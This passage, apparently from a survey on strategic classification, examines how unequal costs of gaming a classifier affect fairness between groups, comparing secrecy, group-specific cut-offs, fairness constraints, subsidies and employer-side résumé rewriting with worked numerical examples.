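| No usable signal | falls without limit | falls without limit | 0.50 | 0.25 |

When people take the signal at face value, more noise narrows the payoff gap, closes it and then reverses it. Members of A lose more because they can adjust more easily, so they make larger adjustments in response to a misleading signal. The gap in average scores doesn't change, because the mistakes cancel out. When people update their beliefs using the signal, the payoff gap is smallest at an intermediate level of noise. At that level they still trust the signal enough to be misled by it, whereas at very high levels they ignore it and rely on their initial beliefs. Avasarala and colleagues find this dip only when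 people are sufficiently unsure of their initial beliefs. Otherwise the payoff gap shrinks steadily as noise increases.

For people who update their beliefs, the effect on scores depends on what they believed at first. In the one-feature case, noise narrows the score gap if they initially underestimated the feature's weight and widens it if they overestimated it. The effect also depends on which group knew more at first. If only A knows that the feature counts, full disclosure cuts the score gap from 1 to 0.5. If only B knows, full disclosure changes a lead of 0.5 for B into a lead of 0.5 for A.

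Avasarala and colleagues treat the noise level that closes the payoff gap as best for fairness, though they acknowledge that this conflicts with people's payoffs. The conflict is serious because, in the table, secrecy narrows the gap only by making both groups worse off. At a noise level of 1, people who take the signal at face value have equal payoffs because they all get nothing.

The model also has no cut-off, so it cannot show how secrecy affects errors. In the running example, a secret cut-off of 0.5 would produce no errors in either group as long as nobody adjusted. But secret rules tend to leak, and Kleinberg and Raghavan warn that secrecy favours insiders who know how the system works. If only members of A learn the cut-off, the decision-maker accepts 40% of A's unqualified members. If she then raises it to 0.7 to stop them, and B's members still don't know it, she rejects 40% of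 B's qualified members, compared with 20% if she had published the new cut-off.

Secrecy also makes it harder for people to improve in the ways the decision-maker wants. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* cites work by Shavit, Edelman and Axelrod showing that transparency can benefit the decision-maker when gaming and improvement go together. Even when the rule is published, people may not know which activities affect the outcome. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) includes this problem in its model.

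Ignorance therefore strengthens the error pattern if the high-cost group is also less informed, which seems likely when both disadvantages come from a lack of money and connections. If the low-cost group is less informed, the pattern weakens and may reverse.

### When the decision-maker misjudges costs or has other aims

Hu and colleagues assume that the decision-maker knows which original features make someone qualified, but they say this assumption is not central. They make it to isolate the effect of unequal costs, and they report that their general findings also hold when the decision-maker has to learn from samples which features qualify someone. That remark does not cover the costs, which a real college or lender would also have to estimate.

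If she gets the costs wrong, she may publish a cut-off outside the sensible range. Suppose she believes that raising a score costs everyone 20 per unit in the running example. She expects a reach of 0.05, publishes 0.55, and accepts 30% of A's unqualified members and 10% of B's. If she believes it costs everyone 4 per unit, she publishes 0.75 and rejects 10% of A's qualified members and 30% of B's. In both cases the two groups get the same kind of error, but A is still treated more leniently. Its effective cut-off stays 0.1 below B's because that difference depends on people's actual costs, not on her beliefs.

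She may also weigh social burden against errors. Suppose the groups are equally large and she considers an average social burden of 0.1 as bad as misclassifying 10% of applicants. Her best cut-off is then about 0.57, below the range that Hu and colleagues consider sensible. At that cut-off, she accepts 27% of A's unqualified members and 7% of B's, and rejects no qualified applicants.

A selective college has fewer places than qualified applicants. If it can take only 30% of all applicants, it has to publish a cut-off of 0.85, which rejects 30% of A's qualified members and 50% of B's. Neither group has false positives. But if the college aims to admit the 30% with the highest original scores (0.7 or above), there are again false positives in A and false negatives in B, because it admits members of A who start between 0.65 and 0.7 in place of members of B who start between 0.7 and 0.75.

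Dropping this assumption weakens the strict division into two kinds of error, but A keeps its advantage. As long as the other assumptions hold, a single cut-off cannot be more lenient to B than to A, even if the costs are misjudged or the aim changes.

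## Group-specific cut-offs and fairness constraints

With a single cut-off, members of group A can be accepted from a lower starting score than members of group B. The most direct remedy is to publish a separate cut-off for each group. In the running example, cut-offs of 0.7 for A and 0.6 for B make both effective cut-offs 0.5, so the decision-maker accepts every qualified person and nobody else.

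### Why high costs help a group with its own cut-off

Separate cut-offs also reverse the difference in social burden, the average cost that qualified people would have to incur to be accepted. The burden is 0.2 for A and 0.1 for B, whereas under a single rule B's burden is always double A's.

Qualified people who have to adjust have an average adjustment cost of 0.5 in both groups, but they make up 40% of A's qualified members and only 20% of B's. If raising a score by one unit costs k, the cut-off that produces no errors is 0.5 + 1/k and the burden is 1/k, so the group with higher costs has the lower burden.

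Braverman and Garg make a similar point in a remark and note that it seems at odds with Milli and colleagues' findings. They prove it for efficiency, which is accuracy minus qualified people's adjustment costs, and they allow rules that accept people with some probability. The most efficient rule of this kind gives nobody a reason to adjust. A rule that gives the low-cost group no reason to adjust gives the high-cost group none either, so it is equally efficient for both. The best rule for the high-cost group is therefore at least as efficient as the best rule for the low-cost group. In the running example, this also holds for ordinary cut-offs, where efficiency is 0.9 for A with a cut-off of 0.7 and 0.95 for B with a cut-off of 0.6.

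High costs therefore don't harm B's qualified members in themselves. They even protect them, because B's unqualified members can't climb far and the decision-maker needs only a small margin against them. The harm comes from sharing a cut-off with people who can climb further. (This depends on adjustment being pure gaming. If it also made people more qualified, high costs would hold B back under any rule.)

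Who gains from separate cut-offs depends on the single cut-off they replace. If it was 0.7, nothing changes for A, but B's burden falls from 0.4 to 0.1 and the decision-maker stops rejecting 20% of B's qualified members. If it was 0.6, nothing changes for B, but the decision-maker stops accepting 20% of A's unqualified members, and the burden on A's qualified members rises from 0.05 to 0.2.

A's qualified members could reasonably object, because someone in A who starts at 0.65 has to incur a cost of 0.25 to be accepted, while an equally qualified member of B incurs none. The same is true, to varying degrees, of everyone in A who starts between 0.5 and 0.7.

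Group membership is also an imperfect guide to costs. If some members of B are rich enough to have A's costs, a cut-off of 0.6 accepts 20% of the unqualified people among them. If some members of A have B's costs, a cut-off of 0.7 rejects 20% of the qualified people among them. Separate cut-offs remove the errors caused by cost differences between groups, but not those caused by cost differences within a group, unless the decision-maker can observe each person's costs.

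### Legal limits

Separate cut-offs are often illegal when race or sex defines the groups. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 prohibits employers from using different cut-off scores on employment tests based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits lenders from discriminating on those grounds and others, including marital status. In 2023 the Supreme Court ruled against the race-conscious admissions programmes of Harvard and the University of North Carolina.

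Under the US doctrine of disparate impact, a rule that ignores group membership can also be unlawful if it disproportionately excludes one group without sufficient justification. An executive order of April 2025 directed federal agencies to make enforcing this doctrine a low priority. The order reduces the pressure on employers and lenders to reconsider a single cut-off, but it doesn't allow them to use separate cut-offs for different groups.

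European Union law sets similar limits. In 2011 the Court of Justice struck down an exemption that had let insurers charge men and women different premiums when statistics showed that their risks differed, so greater accuracy was not enough to justify treating individuals differently by sex.

These laws are less of an obstacle when the groups are defined by family income or schooling, which US discrimination law generally doesn't protect. A college could set a lower test score for applicants from poor families. Such a rule might also follow adjustment costs more closely than one based on race, since those costs differ largely because some people have less money.

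Much of the research on fair classification looks for a single rule that treats groups more equally. In *Unfairness Despite Awareness*, Estornell, Das and colleagues (2021) let the decision-maker use group membership to build the classifier but not to apply it. They consider this consistent with most policy frameworks.

### Equal error rates under a single cut-off

A fairness constraint requires some statistic to be equal, or nearly equal, across groups. Two of the best known come from a 2016 paper by Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro. Equal opportunity requires the same false-negative rate in each group, or equivalently

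P(accepted | qualified, A) = P(accepted | qualified, B)

Equalised odds requires this and also the same false-positive rate:

P(accepted | unqualified, A) = P(accepted | unqualified, B)

An older constraint, demographic parity, requires equal acceptance rates regardless of who is qualified. The table applies all three to the running example, counting errors after people have responded.

| Published cut-off | Qualified people rejected (A, B) | Unqualified people accepted (A, B) | Acceptance rate (A, B) |
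|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0%, 0% | 20%, 0% | 60%, 50% |
| 0.65 | 0%, 10% | 10%, 0% | 55%, 45% |
| 0.7 | 0%, 20% | 0%, 0% | 50%, 40% |

Among the sensible cut-offs, from 0.6 to 0.7, only 0.6 gives equal opportunity. At that cut-off, the classifier accepts 20% of A's unqualified members, and B's burden is still double A's. Only 0.7 gives equal false-positive rates, so no cut-off in the range gives equalised odds.

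A's effective cut-off is always 0.1 below B's, so people who start between the two get different decisions depending on their group. The false-positive rates differ if those people are unqualified, and the false-negative rates differ if they are qualified. A cut-off outside the range equalises both rates only if it accepts or rejects everybody, although a rule that leaves some decisions to chance can also equalise them. The gap between the effective cut-offs also makes demographic parity impossible.

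Equal opportunity can still help B considerably. When A makes up 70% of the applicants, a decision-maker who only wants to minimise errors publishes a cut-off of 0.7. Equal opportunity would require her to publish 0.6 instead, which raises her errors from 3% to 7% of all applicants. She then stops rejecting qualified members of B, and their burden falls from 0.4 to 0.1. If she equalised false-positive rates instead, she would stay at 0.7, the worst cut-off in the range for B.

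When she measures the error rates also matters. Before anyone responds, a cut-off of 0.65 gives both groups the same error rates and so appears to satisfy equalised odds. If she checked the constraint on data from before people respond, she would miss the difference that appears later.

### When a fair classifier becomes less fair than an ordinary one

Estornell and colleagues show that a constraint checked on old data can even make matters worse. They compare an ordinary classifier, which maximises accuracy, with a "fair" one that maximises

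(1 − α) · accuracy − α · |M₁ − M₀|

M₁ and M₀ are the two groups' acceptance rates, true-positive rates or false-positive rates, and α is the weight on fairness. The decision-maker builds both classifiers from original features and does not anticipate gaming. Everyone has the same costs of adjusting their features, but one group tends to have higher scores.

The fair classifier can become the less fair one, as in this hypothetical example. Suppose two equally large groups have scores between 0 and 1. The share of people who start below x is x² in the higher-scoring group and 2x − x² in the lower-scoring group. People are qualified from 0.6 upwards, and everyone can raise their score by up to 0.3. The ordinary classifier has a cut-off of 0.6. The decision-maker requires the fair classifier to keep the difference in acceptance rates to at most 32 percentage points, and the most accurate way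 to do so on the original scores is a cut-off of 0.8.

| | Ordinary cut-off, 0.6 | Fair cut-off, 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in acceptance rates before people respond | 48 points | 32 points |
| Difference after they respond | 42 points | 50 points |
| Share of applicants misclassified before they respond | 0% | 20% |
| Share misclassified after they respond | 30% | 10% |

The difference in acceptance rates is 2t(1 − t) at an effective cut-off of t. It is largest at 0.5 and smaller towards either end of the scale, where nearly everybody or nearly nobody is accepted. Gaming lowers both effective cut-offs by 0.3, which moves the ordinary classifier's from 0.6 to 0.3 and the fair classifier's from 0.8 to 0.5, where the difference is largest. The fair classifier becomes less fair than the ordinary one whenever people can raise their scores by more than 0.2, until they can raise them so far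 that both classifiers accept everyone.

Estornell and colleagues prove (Theorem 1) that, for a single score, such a reversal happens for some range of reaches if and only if the fair cut-off is stricter than the ordinary one. They assume that a person's chance of being qualified and their chance of belonging to the higher-scoring group each cross a benchmark value only once as scores rise.

By Theorem 2, the fair cut-off is stricter than the ordinary one for some values of α when the higher-scoring group is over-represented just above the ordinary cut-off. The decision-maker can then narrow the difference between groups by rejecting these borderline people. But that leaves them just below the new cut-off, where they have the most to gain from gaming.

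The stricter classifier can also become the more accurate one, as it does in the table. Theorem 3 shows that this happens when a clean cut-off separates qualified from unqualified people and enough people can game the classifier. A constraint that the decision-maker adopted to improve fairness, accepting lower accuracy, can therefore increase accuracy and reduce fairness instead.

Estornell and colleagues tested this on three datasets, with race as the group: whether law students pass the bar exam, whether communities have high crime, and whether defendants reoffend. With a single feature, the fair cut-off was usually the stricter one. For models with many features, they tested three standard types of classifier and two methods of imposing fairness. Reversals were common in the law-school and crime data for every combination of constraint and method, but rare or absent in the reoffending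 data, where the useful features were less closely tied to race.

The researchers simulated people's responses, as in most of this literature. The results are a strong argument against using a constraint without considering gaming, but a weaker one against constraints in general. However, anticipating the response isn't always enough. In the hypothetical example, a decision-maker who knew that everyone could gain 0.3 could keep the difference within 32 points only by publishing a cut-off of 0.5 or less, or by rejecting everyone. Either way, she would misclassify at least 40% of applicants.

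### How constraints change the incentive to game

A fairness constraint changes the cut-offs, and so changes how many people find gaming worthwhile. *Fairness Interventions as (Dis)Incentives for Strategic Manipulation* (Zhang, Khalili and colleagues, 2022) studies this with a different model of gaming. Its main example is a student who pays someone else to sit an exam. The price doesn't depend on how many points the student needs, and the outcome is uncertain because even a well-qualified stand-in can do badly. In the model, only unqualified people game, and each group has its own cut-off.

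An unqualified person's gain from gaming is the increase in their chance of acceptance. Suppose scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 10, centered on 40 for unqualified people and 60 for qualified people. If the price of a stand-in is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across unqualified people, the share who pay it equals the gain.

| Cut-off | Chance of passing if unqualified | Chance of passing with a stand-in | Share of unqualified people who game |
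|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 84% | 99.9% | 16% |
| 40 | 50% | 98% | 48% |
| 50 | 16% | 84% | 68% |
| 60 | 2% | 50% | 48% |
| 70 | 0.1% | 16% | 16% |

Gaming is most attractive at a middling cut-off, because unqualified people often pass a low one anyway and even a good stand-in often fails a high one. A decision-maker who anticipates gaming therefore moves the cut-off away from the middle (Theorem 1). She raises an already high cut-off if most of the group is unqualified and lowers an already low one if most of it is qualified, whereas in the standard model anticipating gaming leads her to raise the cut-off. These statements assume that the gain from accepting a qualified person equals the loss from accepting an unqualified one. When one group is mostly qualified and the other mostly unqualified, moving the cut-offs this way can widen the difference between the groups (Theorem 2).

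A fairness constraint usually lowers one group's cut-off and raises the other's. Whether the constraint encourages gaming depends on where each cut-off started and how far it moves. In the table, lowering a cut-off from 70 to 60 triples the share of unqualified people who game, while lowering it from 60 to 30 reduces that share by two-thirds.

Zhang and colleagues find conditions under which a fairness constraint encourages gaming in one group and discourages it in the other (Theorem 5), and conditions under which it discourages gaming in both (Theorem 6). In one of the cases in Theorem 5, a large and mostly qualified group games more under the constraint, while a small and mostly unqualified group games less. The decision-maker would lose a lot by moving the large group's cut-off far, so she lowers the small group's cut-off instead, well past the point where gaming is most attractive.

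Less gaming doesn't always mean fewer errors. In the table, lowering the cut-off from 60 to 30 increases the share of unqualified people who get in from 25% to 87%, because most of them no longer need a stand-in.

If the cost of gaming is low enough, a fairness constraint can also move both groups' cut-offs in the same direction, and both groups may game more. Zhang and colleagues found this for Black and Hispanic borrowers in simulations with US credit scores. For white and Asian borrowers, equal opportunity and demographic parity could have opposite effects on gaming. Zhang and colleagues had no data on the cost of gaming, so they assumed a range of values.

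They also show that a lender who ignores gaming can profit from a fairness constraint (Theorem 4). Her unconstrained cut-offs are wrong because she chose them for people who don't game, and the constraint may happen to correct them. In one simulation, equal opportunity raised the lender's average payoff from 0.181 to 0.201 for Asian applicants and from 0.396 to 0.397 for white applicants. The gains are small, and a lender who anticipated gaming would not need the constraint to correct her cut-offs.

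### Constraining the burden directly

Equal acceptance rates don't guarantee equal burdens. Suppose a lender rejects half of group A and half of group B, but the rejected members of A are 10 points short on average and those of B are 20 points short. If each point costs 1 and members already accepted pay nothing, the average cost of acceptance is 5 in A and 10 in B. If each point costs members of B twice as much, their average is 20.

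Keswani and Celis generalise this in two theorems. For costs that rise at different rates along the scale, they put upper and lower limits on the difference in burden, using the acceptance rates, the cut-offs and how far below them the rejected people are. Theorem 3.3 covers groups with the same costs and Theorem 3.4 covers groups with different costs. When costs are linear and equal and the acceptance rates are the same, the limits coincide and give

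G = P · (d_B − d_A)

Here P is the share of each group that the classifier rejects, and d_A and d_B are the average distances by which the rejected members of A and B fall short. Fairness constraints on acceptance rates control P but do not directly affect d_A or d_B.

This can leave a wide range of outcomes. Keswani and Celis also allowed separate cut-offs for the Black and white borrowers in their credit data, and tried every pair. Among pairs with nearly equal acceptance rates, the social gap ranged from 12 points in favour of Black borrowers to 30 points against them.

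They therefore propose choosing the most accurate classifier whose social gap is no greater than a set limit. On the credit data, a limit of zero reduced accuracy from 88% to 86%. They also tested the method on census records of about 251,000 Californians, predicting who earned more than $50,000. They assumed that people could change their occupation, type of employer and working hours, and that every change cost Black people twice as much as it cost white people.

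| Classifier | Black acceptance rate minus white rate | Social gap |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | −11 points | 2.23 |
| Equal acceptance rates | 1 point | 1.12 |
| Limit on the social gap | 24 points | 0.04 |

Equalising acceptance rates halved the gap, and limiting the gap directly almost removed it. Accuracy fell only from 84% to 82%, but the classifier now accepted Black people at a much higher rate than white people. (In this test, the burden was an average over everyone, not just those who earned more than $50,000.)

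In the running example, if she may use separate cut-offs, 0.7 for A and 0.6 for B already meet a limit of zero, since B has the lower burden. If she must use a single cut-off, it has to be 0.5 or lower to meet that limit, because B's burden is double A's at any higher cut-off. At 0.5 she accepts 40% of A's unqualified members and 20% of B's. Keswani and Celis's method for several features allows each group its own cut-off, so the legal restrictions described above would apply to it in many settings.

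A limit is also better than exact equality. With A's cut-off at 0.7, the two groups' burdens would be equal if B's cut-off were about 0.64. Raising B's cut-off from 0.6 to that level just to equalize the burdens would double B's burden and reject 8% of its qualified members.

Keswani and Celis see adjustment mainly as a way for people to challenge a wrong decision, so they want it to be equally easy for every group. They acknowledge that making adjustment easier could lead to more gaming, but argue that weak features do not justify letting the majority game them more easily.

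### Protecting the group with the most errors

*Minimax Group Fairness in Strategic Classification*, by Emily Diana, Saeed Sharifi-Malvajerdi and Ali Vakilian, instead minimises the highest group error rate. Its classifier sees only a person's features, so the same rule applies to every group.

In the running example, this criterion gives a cut-off of 0.65 regardless of group sizes, which harms B if B is the larger group. It protects B, the high-cost group, when B is the minority. If A makes up 70% of applicants, for example, the cut-off falls from 0.7 to 0.65, and the decision-maker rejects 10% of B's qualified members instead of 20%.

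Finding the classifier is harder with several groups than with one. For separable costs, and under some further conditions, Diana and colleagues extend Hardt and colleagues' search for one number to one number per group. Their method tries every combination of candidate values. For 1,000 people, that is about a million combinations with two groups and a trillion with four.

For other kinds of cost, they repeat two steps. They find the classifier with the fewest errors, counting some groups' errors more heavily than others', and then increase the weight on groups with high error rates. The decision-maker picks one of the resulting classifiers at random and publishes it before anyone responds. The number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but each round requires solving a difficult problem, and in their experiments they used a rule of thumb instead.

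They tested the approach on four datasets covering crime, reoffending, credit and heart failure, each with 299 to 7,164 records. They mainly compared it with a simpler method that ignores gaming at first and then makes the classifier stricter by the average reach. The two methods did about equally well when all groups had the same reach, but the simpler one fell further behind as the groups' reaches diverged.

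In the running example, if A makes up 70% of the applicants, the average reach is 0.17 and the simpler method gives a published cut-off of 0.67. The error rates are then 3% for A and 7% for B, because the average mostly reflects A's reach. When Diana and colleagues also tried to keep overall errors low, their method usually offered better trade-offs than the alternatives, though over a fairly narrow range.

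### Whether to publish the constraint

Lv, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Partial Fairness Awareness*, argue that disclosing a fairness constraint and hiding it both do harm. They attribute the reversals that Estornell and colleagues found to people knowing the constraint. But they also prove that, in their model, hiding the constraint lets fewer qualified people in (Theorem 1) and makes both groups spend more on adjusting their features (Proposition 1), because people aim at the wrong target.

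Their compromise is to publish a list of possible constraints without revealing which one is in force. People might initially consider four options equally likely, then apply repeatedly and revise their beliefs after each decision. In their experiments, this led to smaller differences between groups and more qualified people being accepted than either full openness or full secrecy did.

The diagnosis is doubtful, however. In Estornell and colleagues' model, people respond to the cut-off whether or not they know that the decision-maker chose it for fairness. Keeping the constraint secret would prevent a reversal only if it also kept people from working out the cut-off. Lv and colleagues prove that beliefs converge on the true constraint, so any protection that uncertainty provides might be temporary. The process also requires people to apply repeatedly, which is more realistic for online platforms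 than for mortgages or university places.

Other work replaces equality between groups with individual fairness, the principle that similar people should get similar decisions. Fixed cut-offs violate this principle, so *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* looks for randomised rules that satisfy it. *Beyond Independent Manipulation* (2026) points out that the principle changes how people game the classifier. Under a group constraint, each person can respond to the rule without considering anyone else. Under individual fairness, a rejected applicant can instead copy the features of a similar applicant the classifier has already accepted. This could create a new advantage for people who know successful applicants.

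## Paying for or equalising the adjustment

A decision-maker could reduce the difference in the groups' adjustment costs, which separate cut-offs and fairness constraints leave unchanged, by paying part of group B's costs or by making the same adjustment for everyone. Neither is certain to help B, because a decision-maker who changes how far people can adjust their features often has a reason to change the cut-off too.

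### Paying part of group B's costs

Hu and colleagues study a proportional subsidy. Members of B pay a fraction β of the cost of any adjustment, and the decision-maker pays the rest. She chooses β and the published cut-off σ together, to minimise her penalty for errors plus λ times the subsidy bill, where λ is the weight she gives to money. The bill is

(1 − β) ∫ [c_B(σ) − c_B(x)] P_B(x) dx

P_B(x) is the density of original scores in B, and the integral runs from B's effective cut-off to σ. People outside that range don't adjust, so they claim nothing.

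The subsidy has two opposing effects. It lets members of B adjust their features further, so at any given cut-off more of them get in, and they pay less. But the decision-maker had not raised the cut-off because she risked losing qualified members of B. Once they can adjust further, she can set a stricter cut-off, which keeps out more of A's unqualified members.

In the running example, subsidising half of B's costs gives both groups a reach of 0.2, and a cut-off of 0.7 then makes no errors. The subsidy costs 0.1 per member of B. If λ is 0.5, this is the decision-maker's best choice whether the groups are equally large or A makes up 70% of the applicants. The subsidy's effect on B depends on the cut-off she would have published without it.

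| | Equal groups, cut-off rises from 0.6 to 0.7 | A is 70%, cut-off stays at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified B rejected | 0% before, 0% after | 20% before, 0% after |
| Unqualified A accepted | 20% before, 0% after | 0% before, 0% after |
| Social burden, B | 0.10 before, 0.20 after | 0.40 before, 0.20 after |
| Social burden, A | 0.05 before, 0.20 after | 0.20 before, 0.20 after |

(With equal groups, the table assumes that she minds false negatives slightly more than false positives, and so starts at 0.6.)

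If the cut-off stays at 0.7, the subsidy benefits B and nobody loses. If the cut-off rises from 0.6 to 0.7, only the decision-maker gains. A member of B who starts at 0.55 then pays 0.75 instead of 0.5, even with half the cost covered. A member of B who is only just qualified pays 1 both before and after the subsidy. Starting 0.05 higher saved 0.5 before the subsidy but saves only 0.25 after it, because the subsidy halves the cost of each point.

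### Hu and colleagues' example

Hu and colleagues give a case in which some members of B also lose their places. The groups are the same size, scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, both errors carry a penalty of 1, and λ is 3/4. The cost curves are 8√x + x for A and 12√x for B. Members of A are qualified if they score at least 0.4, and members of B if they score at least 0.3.

Without a subsidy, the cut-off that makes no errors in B satisfies

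12√σ = 12√0.3 + 1

which gives σ ≈ 0.398. The cut-off that makes no errors in A satisfies

8√σ + σ = 8√0.4 + 0.4 + 1

which gives σ ≈ 0.546. At 0.398 she wrongly accepts 12.8% of A, and at 0.546 she would wrongly reject 13.0% of B. She therefore publishes 0.398, by a narrow margin.

With a subsidy available, her best choice is to publish 0.546 and leave B to pay 55.8% of its costs. B's effective cut-off ℓ is then the solution of

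0.558 × 12 × (√0.546 − √ℓ) = 1

which is about 0.348.

| | Without the subsidy | With the subsidy |
|---|---|---|
| Published cut-off | 0.398 | 0.546 |
| Effective cut-off for A (ideally 0.4) | 0.272 | 0.400 |
| Effective cut-off for B (ideally 0.3) | 0.300 | 0.348 |
| Share of A wrongly accepted | 12.8% | 0% |
| Share of B wrongly rejected | 0% | 4.8% |

Members of B who start between 0.3 and 0.348 are qualified but no longer get in. The decision-maker could have kept them by cutting B's share of the cost to about 44%, but the extra subsidy would have cost her more than the errors it removed.

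Applicants who are still accepted pay more. A member of B who starts at 0.39 previously needed only a tiny increase, which cost about 0.08. Reaching 0.546 costs about 1.38, of which the decision-maker pays 0.61 and the applicant 0.77, so the applicant's payoff falls from 0.92 to 0.23. Members of A receive no subsidy and must pay the full cost of reaching the higher cut-off, and those who start between 0.272 and 0.4 lose their undeserved places.

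The decision-maker gains, since her errors fall from 6.4% of applicants to 2.4% and her total penalty, including the subsidy, falls from about 0.064 to 0.052 per applicant.

### What the theorem proves

The example proves Hu and colleagues' Theorem 2, that for some combinations of costs, score distributions, true cut-offs, group sizes and penalties, the decision-maker's best proportional subsidy benefits no one in either group and harms some members of both. The theorem does not establish how often subsidies do harm. Podimata likewise summarises it as showing that a subsidy *can* lead to worse outcomes. Hu and colleagues add further examples to argue that the harm isn't confined to rare cases.

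Their example shows how much the subsidy's effect depends on the starting point. If A had made up 51% of the applicants instead of half, the decision-maker would have published 0.546 even without a subsidy. The same subsidy would then have reduced the share of B wrongly rejected from 13.0% to 4.8% without making anyone worse off.

They prove a weaker result for flat subsidies, which cover a member's costs up to a fixed amount and leave them to pay any excess. Both groups can be worse off on average, but the theorem doesn't rule out gains for some individuals. In the running example, a flat subsidy of 1 would also give B a reach of 0.2. If the cut-off then rose from 0.6 to 0.7, someone in B who starts at 0.55 would face a cost of 1.5. The subsidy would cover 1 of that, so they would pay 0.5, as before. Every other member of B would also pay the same as before, so the whole loss would fall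 on A.

As a safeguard, Hu and colleagues suggest that a conscientious decision-maker should classify people the same way after offering a subsidy as before. This works only if she keeps the published cut-off fixed. Accepting the same people isn't enough, because in the running example the subsidy makes members of B pay more even though none of them loses their place.

Holding the cut-off fixed protects applicants but leaves the decision-maker worse off. In Hu and colleagues' example, if she kept it at 0.398 and still paid 44.2% of B's costs, members of B at 0.232 or above would get in. She would wrongly accept 6.8% of B as well as 12.8% of A, and her subsidy would be funding the extra errors. A decision-maker who cares only about errors and money would rather offer no subsidy, so she would pay one and keep the cut-off fixed only if she had other motives or an outside rule required it.

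### A world without gaming

Hu and colleagues also prove that the decision-maker and both groups can all prefer a world where nobody can game the classifier. In their example, raising a score by one unit costs 3 in A and 4 in B, and the true cut-offs are again 0.4 and 0.3. If the decision-maker offers no subsidy, she picks the cut-off that produces as many false positives in A as false negatives in B. The average payoffs below are calculated from their figures.

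| | No gaming possible | Gaming, no subsidy | Gaming with a subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published cut-off | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.733 |
| Share of costs that B pays | – | 100% | 80.6% |
| Share of A wrongly accepted | 5% | 9% | 0% |
| Share of B wrongly rejected | 5% | 9% | 12% |
| Average payoff, A | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| Average payoff, B | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.42 |

Gaming makes even the low-cost group worse off on average, because the decision-maker responds with a much higher cut-off and qualified people must bear the cost of adjusting their features to reach it. However, members of A who start between 0.31 and 0.35 get in only if they can game.

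This result also describes something that can happen but need not. In the running example, B and the decision-maker always do better without gaming. A's average payoff is 0.5 without gaming and also 0.5 with gaming at a cut-off of 0.6, so A does better without gaming only if the cut-off with gaming would be above 0.6.

### Paying for improvement

The case for subsidies is stronger when they pay for adjustments that make people more qualified. Liu and colleagues consider subsidies in a model in which people decide whether to invest in a qualification. In the earlier example based on that model, only a rule fitted to group A could last, and under that rule 50% of A and 20% of B invested.

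Suppose a subsidy covers 40% of B's investment costs, so that they range from 0 to 1.2 instead of from 0 to 2. If the decision-maker keeps the rule fitted to A, 33% of B invest. A rule fitted to B can now last as well, because under it 42% of B and 40% of A invest. B's investment rate rises in either case, but A's could fall from 50% to 40%. Liu and colleagues prove more generally that, with a large enough subsidy, the high-cost group invests more at every resulting equilibrium, though the other group may invest less.

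*To Give or Not to Give?* (Chen, Vorobeychik and colleagues, 2025) studies a lender that can give rejected applicants a plan for becoming creditworthy, such as paying off debt. Each plan reveals a profile that the lender would approve. Applicants share these profiles on online forums, and others misreport their circumstances to match them. The lender gains when applicants follow their plans but loses when others misreport, so it often does best by withholding plans from most applicants. More people can then get a loan only by misreporting, and the burden often falls hardest on disadvantaged groups.

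Chen and colleagues propose that a third party, such as a government, pay part of the cost of following a plan. This makes following a plan more attractive relative to copying, so giving out plans is less risky for the lender. They find that subsidies reduce the average cost of getting approved, narrow the differences between groups and lead lenders to offer more plans. Unlike fines for misreporting, subsidies don't require the lender to detect liars, so they don't risk punishing honest applicants.

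Their lender never changes its classifier, whereas in Hu and colleagues' example the harm comes from the lender's reaction to the subsidy. A real lender could still tighten its rule after the subsidy began, but it would have less reason to if most of the newly approved borrowers had really paid off their debts.

Fee waivers can lower another cost, that of applying. *Classification Under Strategic Self-Selection (2024)* analyses targeted subsidies for a group whose members would not otherwise find it worthwhile to apply. A subsidy moves the group up the order in which groups decide to apply, but the choice of classifier also affects who applies, and the group will still stay away if including it would reduce the accuracy the decision-maker could achieve. If the classifier's scores are calibrated, meaning they match people's actual chances of being qualified, a large enough subsidy guarantees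 that the group applies.

### Making the same adjustment for everyone

Free help for everyone equalises the groups only if it replaces private help. Suppose a free course raises everyone's score by 0.1 in the running example, and people can still pay for further increases at the old prices. The range of sensible cut-offs moves from 0.6–0.7 to 0.7–0.8, and the errors stay the same. If the course instead raises everyone's score by 0.2 and private coaching adds nothing, a cut-off of 0.7 makes no errors and costs nobody anything.

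Rewriting a résumé with a language model seems to resemble the course that leaves nothing more to gain. Cohen, Hsieh and colleagues (2025), in *Two Tickets are Better than One*, found that a model changed a résumé much less the second time they ran it through. They therefore propose that the employer run every submitted résumé through its own language model, score both versions, and accept the candidate if either reaches the cut-off.

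Their model divides a résumé into fundamental features, such as years of experience, and style. A rewrite keeps the fundamentals and replaces the style with a random draw that depends only on the language model. Rewriting costs nothing, but members of A have access to a language model that is more likely to produce a high-scoring style. Candidates submit the original or the rewrite, whichever would score higher. The employer, who can't tell which language model anyone used, accepts as many qualified candidates as possible without accepting any unqualified ones. All its errors are therefore false negatives, and B's qualified members receive at least as many as A's.

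For a résumé that would fail as originally written, the chance of acceptance under the two-ticket scheme is

1 − q_g · q_H

Here q_g is the chance that the rewrite by the candidate's own model also fails, and q_H is the same chance for the employer's model. Suppose A's model gets a particular résumé past the cut-off 60% of the time, B's model 20% and the employer's 50%. With one ticket, the acceptance rates are 60% and 20%. With two, they are 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 80% and 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 60%. Both groups gain, and the gap falls from 40 points to 20, because the employer's rewrite halves each group's chance of failure.

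Cohen and colleagues prove that the scheme never widens the gap and never lowers the acceptance rate of qualified people in either group, as long as the employer's best cut-off stays the same (Theorem 2 and Corollary 2). The cut-off stays the same if the employer's model is no better than A's. The employer has already set it high enough to keep out unqualified people with A's model, so has no reason to raise it when offering everyone a rewrite that is no better. For the same reason, the subsidy in the running example harmed nobody when the cut-off was already 0.7.

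If the employer rewrites each résumé n times, the remaining difference between groups shrinks exponentially with n, and acceptance comes to depend only on the person's original résumé and the employer's model (Theorem 4). This theorem requires the employer's model to be at least as good as A's, but the condition that keeps the cut-off fixed requires it to be no better. An employer can be sure of meeting both requirements only by using a model equivalent to A's.

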